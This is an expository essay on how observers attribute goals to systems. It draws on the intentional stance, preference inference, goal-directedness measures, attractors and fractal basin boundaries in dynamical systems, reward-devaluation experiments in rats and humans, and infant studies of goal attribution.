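Every deterministic machine can be interpreted as having beliefs and a goal. Consider a lamp that turns on or off each time someone presses its button. A theorist can interpret it as believing that a second, imaginary lamp is connected to the same button, and as wanting to match that lamp. Under this interpretation, the real lamp always knows whether the imaginary one is on, updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and always achieves its goal. The same interpretation works for any deterministic machine if the theorist imagines a copy of it that receives the same inputs.

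By contrast, the natural interpretation of a person's brain would probably fail the test, which requires exact Bayesian updating, as Biehl and Virgo acknowledge. People revise their beliefs much more roughly. The test is better suited to checking a particular interpretation of a mechanism than to deciding whether the mechanism has beliefs. It does allow for mistaken beliefs, because the imagined world need not match the real one. The usual versions of the free energy principle don't, because they derive a system's model from its actual surroundings.

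### Unusual goals or bad choices

McGregor and colleagues keep rationality fixed, apart from limits such as a poor memory, and ask which beliefs and goals fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if rationality is unknown too. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy π must find a planner and a reward function for which

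p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function is compatible with the policy π, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

Suppose a man eats cake every afternoon. Several accounts of what he wants predict the same behaviour. Most people would say that he likes cake, would also like to lose weight, and gives in to temptation. But he may want nothing and eat from routine, or want at each moment to do exactly what he does. He may even hate everything he does and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't show which account is right.

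Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. The three strange accounts add almost nothing to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. The ordinary account is likely to be longer, because it also has to distinguish his mistakes from his preferences. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in the ordinary account gives another account of almost the same length. These comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary account is very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann think reasonable languages won't favour it in this way.

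A follower of Dennett could reply that the reversed account is the ordinary one in different words. If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, nobody can consistently bring about what he least wants. This reply rules out a perfectly perverse agent, but it doesn't settle whether the man's choice of cake is a mistake or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason that behaviour alone can't supply. Dennett's presumption that people are mostly rational is one such assumption. The problem matters in practice because some engineers want machines to learn people's values by watching what they do.

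### Goals chosen before looking

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) claims that systems that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a randomly chosen system would have zero probability of being an optimizer. This is surprising if every system can be described as pursuing some goal. The paper doesn't prove the claim, but offers it as one reason to expect the inconsistent errors found in its experiments with language models.

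The two claims are compatible because McGregor and colleagues let the theorist choose a goal after seeing the system, whereas Hägele and colleagues fix the loss first. For example, deterministic devices that ignore their inputs and output A or B for 20 steps can produce 2²⁰ different sequences, or about a million. Each sequence has an environment in which it alone is optimal. But if the theorist picks one of these environments before looking at a device, only one of the possible sequences will be optimal in it. That fraction halves with every extra step, and for endless sequences it is zero.

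This affects how much a good fit proves. If someone names one of these goals in advance and the device then matches it for 20 steps, luck is a poor explanation. If they try a thousand such goals before finding one that fits, a random sequence would match one of them about one time in a thousand. If they write the goal after seeing the sequence, the match is guaranteed.

### How rare are optimizers?

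The claim that optimizers have measure zero depends on how strictly one defines optimization. Consider a system with two variables:

dx/dt = −x + by

dy/dt = −y + cx

If b and c are zero, the state moves straight towards the origin, which is the steepest way to reduce (x² + y²)/2. For other values, the system follows the steepest path down some function only if b equals c. If we draw b and c independently at random between −1 and 1, the probability that they are equal is zero. Exact optimization is therefore infinitely rare here, even if we choose the function after drawing b and c.

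But the squared distance from the origin also changes in a simple way:

d/dt (x² + y²)/2 = −x² − y² + (b + c)xy

This is negative away from the origin whenever b + c is between −2 and 2, which happens with probability one. So almost every system in this family gets steadily closer to the origin, though almost none takes the steepest route.

The double well, which keeps both its stable points under a small constant push, tolerates other small changes too. Let g be any smooth function with values between −1 and 1, and change the rule to

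dx/dt = x − x³ + 0.01g(x)

Almost any such change stops the system from following the slope of V exactly. But V still falls wherever x − x³ is greater than 0.01 in size, which is everywhere except within about 0.01 of 0 and about 0.005 of −1 and 1. Unless g is extremely steep, the system also still has exactly one stable point close to 1.

It is also unclear what "measure zero" means for the collection of all dynamical systems, because there is no standard way to choose one at random. The phrase is clear for a family with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, like the one above.

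Stable end states are still uncommon. If we draw all four coefficients of a two-variable linear system independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the origin is an attractor one time in four. The chance falls rapidly as we add variables. This supports Hägele and colleagues' claim that turning a large system into an optimizer takes considerable effort. But training involves considerable effort, and it doesn't have to produce an exact optimizer. A system that approximately minimises a loss could still pursue that goal persistently. However, if we count such systems as goal-directed, we must also count a marble in a bowl, which meets the same relaxed standard.

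### Excluding empty goals

Several researchers have tried to separate useful attributions of goals from trivial ones. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A device description specifies which outputs follow which inputs, and an agent description specifies what the system is trying to optimise. Shorter descriptions receive higher prior probabilities, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a description that is 20 bits shorter starts out about a million times more probable. The made-to-order goal of the constant device is therefore at a disadvantage, because it contains the whole device description plus a requirement to follow it. Simplicity can thus help to decide whether to attribute a goal, but it helps less in choosing between goals, unless one assumes,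 against Armstrong and Mindermann's warning, that the system chooses well.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022) instead uses interventions to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. If someone swaps the passages behind two doors, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to use the other door. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But an engineer who had known about the cooler would have designed the thermostat differently. As Biehl and Virgo note, this definition takes account of the process that created a system. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent may therefore depend on whether one includes its designer.

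A third approach is to measure how much a goal improves prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, does this without assuming that agents are perfectly rational. It considers agents at every level of competence and, for each level, chooses the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single choice between n options, where option a has utility U(a), such an agent picks a with probability

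q(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

The sum covers all the options b. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β increases it picks the best option more reliably. If the real system picks option a with probability π(a), its score in bits is

G = log₂ n + max Σ π(a) log₂ q(a)

The sum is over all options a, and the maximum is over all values of β. G measures how much better one can predict the system by assuming the goal than by assuming every option is equally likely.

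Suppose a mouse reaches a fork with cheese on the left. If it goes left half the time, G is 0. If it goes left 80 per cent of the time, G is about 0.28 bits, and if it always goes left, G is 1 bit. When success is impossible, as in the doom environment, every option has the same utility, so G is 0. G is also 0 for a fair coin, whatever the goal, and for the lectern if it has only one option, because there is nothing to predict.

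A mouse that always goes right also scores 1 bit, however, because MacDermott and colleagues include every attainable level of utility, even the lowest. G shows that the location of the cheese helps to predict the mouse's choice, but only the sign of β shows whether the mouse approaches the cheese or avoids it. The theorist also has to choose the goal in advance. If the theorist can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, every deterministic device gets the highest possible score.

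Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They imagine a maze without cheese, where one can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. They accept that the score is zero there, but object that every behaviour then counts as equally directed at the cheese. Replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns creates a similar problem. A score of zero seems right in both cases, since knowing the mouse's goal wouldn't help predict its turns. But the score therefore describes a mouse in a particular maze, and a hungry mouse can score zero because it has no useful choice to make.

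Their other objections are harder to answer. A tennis player may want either to win or to win by a certain margin, and if the same shots serve both goals, the method will give both the same score. The method also assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

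Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. The score can still be objective once everyone has agreed on the model, but agreeing on the model includes deciding what counts as a choice. If the theorist treats the next movement of a marble in a bowl as a choice between left, right and staying put, the marble will score highly for the goal of being at the bottom. If she treats the movement as something that happens to the marble, it has no options and scores zero.

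## What a final state reveals about a goal

Even when everyone agrees that an unfamiliar nonlinear system has a goal, an observer can easily misidentify that goal by using the obvious method of letting the system run and looking only at where it stops. A detective who follows a stranger across town and watches him walk into a bank will probably conclude that he was going to the bank, but the detective already knows a great deal about people and banks.

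### Small differences that decide the outcome

One simple dynamical system starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step it multiplies the number by 10 and drops the digit in front of the decimal point. If the dropped digit is 0, the run ends in a state called Left, and if it is 9, the run ends in a state called Right. Otherwise the run continues. A run that starts at 0.4730 ends at Left after four steps, and one that starts at 0.4739 ends at Right. Someone who saw only the second run might say that the system was aiming for Right, although changing the fourth decimal place from 9 to 0 would have sent it to Left.

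An observer who knows the first n digits of the starting value can predict the end state unless all of those digits are from 1 to 8, which is true for a fraction 0.8ⁿ of starting values. Even with ten digits, she can't predict the end state for about 11 per cent of starting values.

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced a measure of this difficulty. Let ε be the error in an observer's knowledge of the start, and let f(ε) be the fraction of starts for which this error leaves the end state uncertain. For small errors,

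f(ε) ∝ ε^α

The exponent α is 1 for the double well, x − x³, because the border between its basins is the single point 0. Halving the error therefore halves the uncertain fraction. In many other systems the border is a fractal, with detail at every scale, and α is less than 1. If α is 0.1, halving the uncertain fraction requires dividing the error by 2^(1/0.1), which is 2¹⁰ or 1,024. The digit rule has an exponent of about 0.097, so one can check this result by hand. Three more digits divide the observer's error by 1,000 but only multiply the uncertain fraction by 0.8³, or about 0.51.

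Grebogi and colleagues concluded that reliably predicting the final state of a nonlinear system with several attractors commonly requires very accurate starting values. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) added that fractal borders between basins of attraction should be common in typical dynamical systems. In a model of connected nerve cells, reducing the uncertainty about the end state by a factor of ten takes about 400,000 times more precision in the starting values, according to *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025). Prediction is harder still if three or more basins share the same border (Wada basins), because a small error could then put the system in any one of many attractors, as *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) points out.

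Counting outcomes over many runs doesn't show how easily a slight nudge could have changed them. *Basin entropy* (2016) notes that the border between two basins can change from smooth to fractal while each basin stays the same size. If half of all runs end on the right, the observer still doesn't know whether a slight nudge would have changed most of them or hardly any.

A system may still have a goal even if small changes in its circumstances alter its final state. A diner who likes fish and lamb equally may order whichever the waiter mentions first. If he mentions the fish first and she orders it, she wanted dinner, but her order doesn't show that she preferred fish. We would also need to know whether she would have ordered fish if he had mentioned the lamb first.

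### Almost everything runs downhill

In the 1970s, the mathematician Charles Conley proved that functions that fall along every trajectory, like V in the double well, exist under very general conditions. Such a function is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a goal. Norton (1995) thinks Conley's result deserves to be called the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems.

Conley's theorem depends on a loose notion of returning, called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if a system that starts there can get back with the help of occasional small jumps, however small the jumps have to be and however long the system has to run between them. Resting points and cycles are chain recurrent. In the double well, 0.5 is not, because the system moves from there towards 1 and very small jumps can't carry it back against the flow.

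Conley showed that every continuous flow on a compact space (roughly, a bounded space that includes its own edges) has a continuous function that stays constant along chain recurrent trajectories and decreases along all others. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, extended the result to systems with random influences and to spaces that aren't compact. So if rules of this kind can describe a marble, a candle flame and a person in her surroundings, each of the three has a function that decreases whenever the system isn't repeating itself. Learning that a system has such a function therefore doesn't help distinguish the person from the marble.

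Conley's proof also shows why the function explains so little. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, outline the steps. For an attractor A, let R be the set of states from which the system never approaches A, and define

ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, R))

where d is distance. This is 0 on A and 1 on R, but it can rise for a while along the way. Conley therefore replaced ℓ(x) with the highest value that ℓ will ever take on the trajectory from x onwards, which can't rise. He averaged the result over the whole future, giving later times less weight, so that it falls steadily. Finally he numbered the attractors and added up their functions with weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. A mathematician has to know where every trajectory goes before writing any of this down, so the finished function summarises the motion and can't be the reason for it.

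The values of Conley's function at different attractors are arbitrary, like the depths of V's two wells. If we number the attractor at 1 first and the one at −1 second, the function equals 1/9 at 1 and 1/3 at −1. Reversing the order swaps these values.

In some systems, Conley's function is constant. Norton describes an angle that moves forward at every step except at two resting points. Tiny jumps past those points can carry the angle all the way round, so every state is chain recurrent and the function never falls. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a stricter definition of recurrence, introduced by Robert Easton in 1978, which requires the sum of all the jumps to be tiny. Fewer states then count as recurrent, and in some systems where Conley's function is constant, another function falls along part of the motion. Which states count as recurrent under Easton's definition can also depend on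 how one measures distance.

A function, like a goal, is much better evidence if someone names it before watching the system. Conley's theorem guarantees only that some function can be found that fits afterwards.

### Lingering where nothing holds the system

A system can also seem to have stopped when it hasn't. A constant push of u = 0.385 on the double well is just enough to remove the left-hand stable point, but the system's velocity, x − x³ + u, is still almost zero near −0.58. A run that starts at −1 takes nearly 240 units of time to get through this region, and spends more than 200 of them within 0.05 of −0.58, before moving quickly to the right. An observer who stopped watching after 150 units would wrongly conclude that the system had settled near −0.58.

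Mathematicians call the slow region a ghost because it remains where a stable and an unstable point have met and cancelled out. Cycles can also leave ghosts, and *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) finds one in the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system derived from a model of convection. After a stable cycle vanishes, the motion becomes chaotic but keeps returning to where the cycle used to be. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) reports that ecologists, neuroscientists and cell biologists are increasingly interested in long transients, and offers algorithms for finding ghosts in models of living systems.

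Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, argue that researchers who explain living things by their attractors miss much of what those things do. Their main example is a cell that crawls towards a chemical, epidermal growth factor. Receptors on the cell's surface detect the chemical and switch each other on. If the receptor network had two stable states, on and off, a single pulse would switch it on for good. A simulated cell with such a network kept heading towards the first signal unless a later one was about seven times as strong.

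Koch and colleagues report that the real network is on the verge of having two stable states. Without growth factor, only "off" is stable, but "on" leaves a ghost. After a pulse, the network stays active for about 40 minutes on average, although the reactions involved take less than a minute. A second pulse during this time prolongs the activity. The cell can therefore keep its direction when the signal is interrupted and still turn when a new signal arrives.

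We can infer very little about what the cell is doing from the final state of this network, because everything that looks purposeful happens during the transient. The network ends up switched off, but we wouldn't say that the cell crawls in order to switch off its receptors.

Someone who identifies goals with attractors could reply that Koch and colleagues looked for the attractor in the wrong system, because the cell and the chemical around it might together have one, with the cell near the source. This is a good reply when the source is steady, and it fits Beer's view that behaviour belongs jointly to an agent and its surroundings. It also means an observer can't find the goal by recording only the network's final state. Koch and colleagues' proposal is still speculative as a general theory of living things. They have detailed experimental evidence for one receptor network, but their work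 on chains of ghosts, which could guide a longer sequence of actions, is theoretical.

### Targets that move

Koch and colleagues also object that a cell's signals keep changing. Each change can create, remove or move stable states, so the state the network is approaching may disappear before the network reaches it.

A system's final state can mislead an observer about its goal, even when the system is a linear controller of a room's temperature, dx/dt = −k(x − x*). Suppose k is 0.5 per hour and someone raises the target x* by one degree every hour. After the first few hours, the room stays two degrees behind the target. If the run stops when the target is 24, the room is at 22, a temperature at which the controller has only ever heated the room.

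Learning can remove the evidence altogether. Suppose the target drifts towards the current state, as people's hopes for a salary may drift towards what they earn:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

dx*/dt = −c(x* − x)

Because cx + kx* stays constant, we can calculate where x and x* will meet. If x starts at 10 and x* at 20, with k equal to 1 and c equal to 0.25, both end at 18. An observer who sees only this final state finds the system exactly at its target and has no reason to think the target was ever different. The system would also have ended at 18 if the target had started at 30 with c equal to 1.5, or if the target had been fixed at 18 throughout.

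### By-products and goals that nobody reaches

These examples already rely on a distinction between what a system aims at and where it ends up. The distinction is familiar from everyday life. When two people play chess and White loses, the final position is one that White spent the whole game trying to avoid. Two people can even produce a stable outcome that neither of them wants. If one sets a heater to bring an office to 24 degrees and the other sets an equally strong cooler to bring it to 18, the temperature changes at the rate

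−k(x − 24) − k(x − 18) = −2k(x − 21)

The office temperature settles at 21 degrees and returns there after someone opens the door. This attractor matches neither person's goal.

An end state can also be a by-product, as death is of living. If reliability were the only test, death would be the best candidate for a human goal. People reach it from every starting point and by many routes, and interference has only delayed it. Heylighen's energy requirement excludes death, but it doesn't exclude by-products that need a constant supply of energy. For example, the heat from a refrigerator keeps a small kitchen slightly warmer than it would otherwise be, and the extra warmth returns after someone airs the room. By Heylighen's definition, that warmth is as good a candidate for the refrigerator's goal as the cold inside it.

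A goal differs from a side effect in what the agent would do if an action produced only one of them. Someone who drives to see her mother also wears down her tyres. She would still make the trip if it did no damage to the tyres, but she wouldn't drive the same distance round a car park just to wear them down. The final state includes both the visit and the worn tyres, so we can't tell from it alone which one she was driving for.

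The same outcome may also serve different goals. Two men stand in a shop doorway in the rain, one to keep dry and the other to meet a friend. Their end state is the same, and their routes may have been too. Once the rain stops, the first man leaves and the second stays. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation does not determine her preferences. A final state is only a tiny part of that record, so it leaves far more possibilities open.

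### The argument from chaos

Some of the same mathematics can also support the intentional stance. In the simple double well, the intentional stance added nothing to the equation. But in a chaotic system, even a correct equation may be little help in predicting the detailed motion. If broad outcomes remain predictable, someone who describes the system by its aims might predict them where someone calculating its exact state would fail.

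Sommerer's example in *The End of Classical Determinism* separates the two kinds of prediction. A particle moves in a double well with some friction while a periodic force shakes it. For suitable settings, the particle ends up moving chaotically in one well or the other and never settles into a repeating pattern. The distance between nearby trajectories grows roughly as e^(0.135t), so an error in the eighth decimal place reaches the size of the well by about t = 136, after some 50 oscillations. Calculating with 20 decimal places extends the forecast only to about 120 oscillations.

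Predicting which well the particle will end up in is much easier. The border between the two basins is fractal, but its exponent is 0.85, so halving the uncertain fraction takes only about 2.3 times more precision. Large regions of starting states contain no border, and for most starts near either attractor, a small error in the starting state doesn't change which well the particle ends up in. A person can therefore be sure the particle will stay on the right without having any idea where on the right it will be. Dennett's forecast that a trader won't buy utilities is coarse in the same way.

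However, we can predict that the particle will stay on the right without assuming that it wants anything. The prediction comes from a map of the basins, which Sommerer made by computing where thousands of starting states lead. Likewise, forecasters can say that July in London will be warmer than January without attributing desires to the atmosphere, even though they can't predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead. Chaos gives people a reason to use a coarser description, but to justify the intentional stance, they also have to show that attributing beliefs and desires predicts the coarse outcomes better than any other available description.

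Knowing a person's goal often lets an observer predict where she will end up, even if her route is unpredictable. Suppose a woman has a ticket for a flight at six. Nobody can calculate the traffic between her house and the airport car by car or map her basins of attraction, but anyone who knows about the ticket can predict that she will probably be at the gate. If the motorway is blocked, she'll take the train, so many of the small differences that alter her route don't alter her destination. The intentional stance works here because her corrections cancel out disturbances that would otherwise grow. Chaos in her surroundings makes those corrections more useful to an observer, but it doesn't cause them.

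The argument fails close to a fractal border, where the broad outcome is as hard to predict as the details. In some systems it fails everywhere. Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott found one by letting the particle move in a second direction. Its two basins are riddled, meaning that in any region around a start that leads to one attractor, however small, some fraction of the starts lead to the other. The exponent is roughly 0.01. Sommerer calculates that placing the particle ten billion times more precisely would reduce the uncertainty about its final well by only about a quarter.

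A riddled basin also removes one of the main reasons for calling an end state a goal. However close the particle is to the attractor on the right, a tiny nudge can still make it end up on the left. These sets are attractors in Milnor's sense but not in the neighbourhood sense. If noise keeps disturbing the particle, it keeps switching between the two sides and never settles in a final well. Saying that it wants to be on the right would not help predict any of this.

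Riddled basins are much less common than chaos. They typically require a symmetry that confines some of the motion to a surface, and the motion on that surface has to be chaotic. Experimenters have found riddled basins in pairs of connected electronic circuits, but a person on her way to the airport probably doesn't behave this way. For most of the journey, small disturbances won't change her destination, though one might if she is still undecided about whether to go.

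### Changing the conditions

An observer can learn much more by disturbing a system than by waiting for it to stop. Pushing it away from its apparent end state can show whether anything brings it back, but the observer has to push in more than one direction. In the double well with u at 0.385, a system lingering at −0.58 returns if pushed to −0.7. If pushed to −0.4, it carries on to the right, which reveals the ghost.

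Recovery alone can't distinguish the two men in the doorway or identify a by-product, so the observer should also change the means available. A marble stops at a barrier in its path, even if there is an easy way around it. The woman with the plane ticket switches to the train, which suggests that she was trying to get to the airport and not just following her usual road.

Changing what an outcome brings is often the most informative way to test whether that outcome is a system's goal. A refrigerator, for example, releases heat into the kitchen. If a separate heater also warms the kitchen, a device that was regulating the kitchen's temperature would cut back, but the refrigerator works harder because it regulates the temperature inside itself. Psychologists run a similar test on animals when they make a food unpleasant and then see whether the animal still works to get it.

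## Experiments that separate goals from end states

A hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. The rat may press because it wants the pellet, or because practice has made pressing a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between these explanations by making the pellets unappealing to the rats.

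### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whatever they did. The training was moderate. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that the rats earned 50 rewards at one press each, then another 50 at an average of nine presses each. Adams and Dickinson then used lithium chloride to make one group ill after eating the food it had worked for, and a control group ill after eating the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to that food.

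When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced nothing. They pressed less if they had an aversion to the food they had worked for than if they had an aversion to the free food. Illness alone can't explain this difference, because both groups had been ill. Later tests also showed that their aversions were about equally strong.

The test must leave out the food, because a disgusting pellet would punish the rat for pressing the lever, and it would soon stop even if it had been pressing from habit. Without food, pressing should drop only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops in this test and a habit if it continues.

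A toy model shows why simply watching the rats wouldn't be enough. Let p be the rate of pressing, v the current value of the food, c the strength of the rat's expectation that pressing brings it, and h the strength of a habit built up by past rewards. A goal-directed rat might follow the first of these rules and a rat with a habit the second:

dp/dt = vc − p

dp/dt = h − p

If v, c and h are all 1, both rats settle at a pressing rate of 1 and return to it at the same speed after any interruption. Their attractors and basins are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by pushing p up or down. But if v drops to 0, the goal-directed rat's pressing falls to about 0.05 after three units of time, while the other rat continues at 1.

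Real rats can change from one kind of behaviour to the other. Nelson describes an experiment that Adams published in 1982, in which rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one for each press. After the food became unpleasant, the rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training pressed about as often as rats that still liked the food. When pressing produced food again, both groups with the aversion cut back, so the heavily trained rats had also learned to dislike it.

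Practice doesn't always turn goal-directed actions into habits. Adams found that rats that pressed about 500 times for 100 rewards remained goal-directed when he fitted the training into two days, but not when he spread it over ten. Rats also form habits sooner when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses, perhaps because pressing faster brings little extra food when availability depends on time. Colwill and Rescorla gave rats several actions and rewards, and found that heavily practised actions were as sensitive to devaluation as moderately practised ones. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues report that goal-directed control appeared to grow with training when food depended on the number of presses.

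Brain experiments also suggest that a habit can override a goal without erasing it. Nelson cites work by Coutureau and Killcross, who temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex in heavily trained rats. The rats became sensitive to the value of the food again, so they must have kept the knowledge that the lever produced it. This supports the view that a goal is a state inside the agent, since a rat can press the lever in the same way whether or not that knowledge controls its behavior.

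A rat may also fail the test because it hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes the food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often.

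In a further experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and those that then tasted the sugar again also performed less of the first action. A rat that keeps working for spoiled food may therefore have a goal but an outdated idea of how much it would enjoy reaching that goal.

### Five failures to produce habits

People obviously have habits. One field study found that people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. Producing a new habit in a laboratory has been much harder. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then let each person eat as much as they wanted of one snack. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing.

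*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra practice. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist, and the extra practice made no significant difference.

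Another version used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. In a third, people earned pictures of coins, some of which then lost their value in an imaginary stock market crash. People avoided the worthless coins about as well with signals they had seen 160 times as with signals they had seen 32 times.

The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the one-day group averaged 1,897 presses and the three-day group 8,642. In Amsterdam, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. Both three-day groups still pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the difference was no smaller than in the one-day groups. In each city, the data were nearly four times as probable if the extra training made no difference to this effect as if it did.

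Some participants kept responding for outcomes they no longer wanted, so these results don't rule out habits. Three days may also be too short for habits to form, which took an average of 66 days in a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite. De Wit and colleagues also reminded their participants each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.

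Later researchers have had mixed results. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a study in four laboratories and found no overall effect of extra training, although there were signs that its effect depended on how stressed people were. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had more success by limiting the time people had to respond. Participants spent four days practising which key to press for each of several symbols, then had to learn new keys for some of them. When they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond, they often pressed the old key, but with more time they could press the new one.

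In this last experiment, a habit changed the result only when people had no time to override it. That makes the devaluation test hard to interpret, because someone who passes may have a strong habit and enough self-control to resist it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that someone can also fail without having a habit, because researchers who don't devalue the outcome enough may mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, a participant may say she is full but still want another sweet, which gives her a good reason to keep pressing.

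### Triangles with bad intentions

Other experiments test the people who attribute goals rather than the animals that may have them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others saw living things, mostly people, though two viewers saw birds. Many described a bully chasing a couple. When Heider and Simmel told another 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people, nearly all of them described the large triangle as aggressive.

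The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals, so viewers' descriptions of them are strong evidence that people can see goals where there are none, as observers did when they described magnetic swimmers as hungry. But Heider and Simmel moved the shapes to suggest a story, so viewers may have picked up a pattern that the film-makers put there. People are also more selective than this experiment suggests. In 2000 Fulvia Castelli and colleagues found that viewers used far fewer words for mental states when shapes drifted at random.

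One explanation for our tendency to see agents, which Macrine describes, is that our ancestors could die if they failed to notice a predator but lost only a little time if they mistook a rustling bush for one. A mind shaped by these risks will produce many false alarms, so a strong impression of purpose is weak evidence that a purpose exists.

### What surprises an infant

György Gergely and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, studied what makes infants see a movement as having a goal. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle until they grew bored. The researchers then removed the barrier. In one test film, the small circle jumped as before, and in another it went straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new.

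A control group had watched the same jumps with the barrier where it blocked nothing, and those infants did not look longer at the jump in the test. The small circle ended up next to the large one in every film, so neither the end state nor the shape of the movement explains the result. The infants who had seen the barrier block the way seem to have expected the circle to take an efficient route to the same place, and to change its route when circumstances changed. Critics can still say that these infants expected short paths without thinking that the circle wanted anything.

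Amanda Woodward (1998) separated the end position of a movement from its object. Infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys swapped places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They responded more to a change of toy than to a change of location.

Efficiency alone is a poor test for a goal. Light takes the quickest route between a point in air and a point in water, and it takes a different route if someone puts a block of glass in the way. But a physicist finds this route by choosing both points first. A particular beam bent by the glass usually ends up somewhere else. The infants' test is stricter because the circle has to reach the same target by whatever efficient route is available. A marble that stops at a barrier with an open path around it would fail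 this test.

### Working backwards from an action

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal. Their model assumes that an agent usually takes efficient steps towards its goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible goal:

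P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

In the barrier experiment, suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the small circle wants to reach the large one with little effort, and a 10 per cent chance that it also enjoys jumping. While the barrier is there, the circle has to jump under either description, so even a hundred jumps leave these probabilities unchanged. Suppose that without the barrier, a circle that only wants to save effort would jump 12 per cent of the time, and one that also enjoys jumping would jump 88 per cent of the time. A single jump after the barrier is removed then raises the probability that the circle enjoys jumping from 10 to 45 per cent.

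In the experiments, people watched an animated figure move around an obstacle towards one of three marked places, and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The version of the model that best matched their average ratings, with a correlation of about 0.97, allowed the figure's goal to change. A version with a fixed goal did worse, because people quickly revised their judgements when the figure turned back.

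The close fit shows that people judge as if they assume that others act fairly efficiently. It doesn't show that their judgements are correct, since the animated figure had no goals. Baker and colleagues also listed the possible goals in advance and assumed that the figure acts fairly efficiently, which avoided much of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

### Attributing goals to robots

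In another barrier test, Kamewari and colleagues (2005) found that infants aged six and a half months expected a person and a humanoid robot to take the efficient route, but not a moving box. A humanlike appearance may therefore help infants at that age, but the 12-month-olds who watched circles show that it isn't necessary. Macrine cites studies in which infants treated objects that didn't look human as agents if the objects took turns as people do in conversation.

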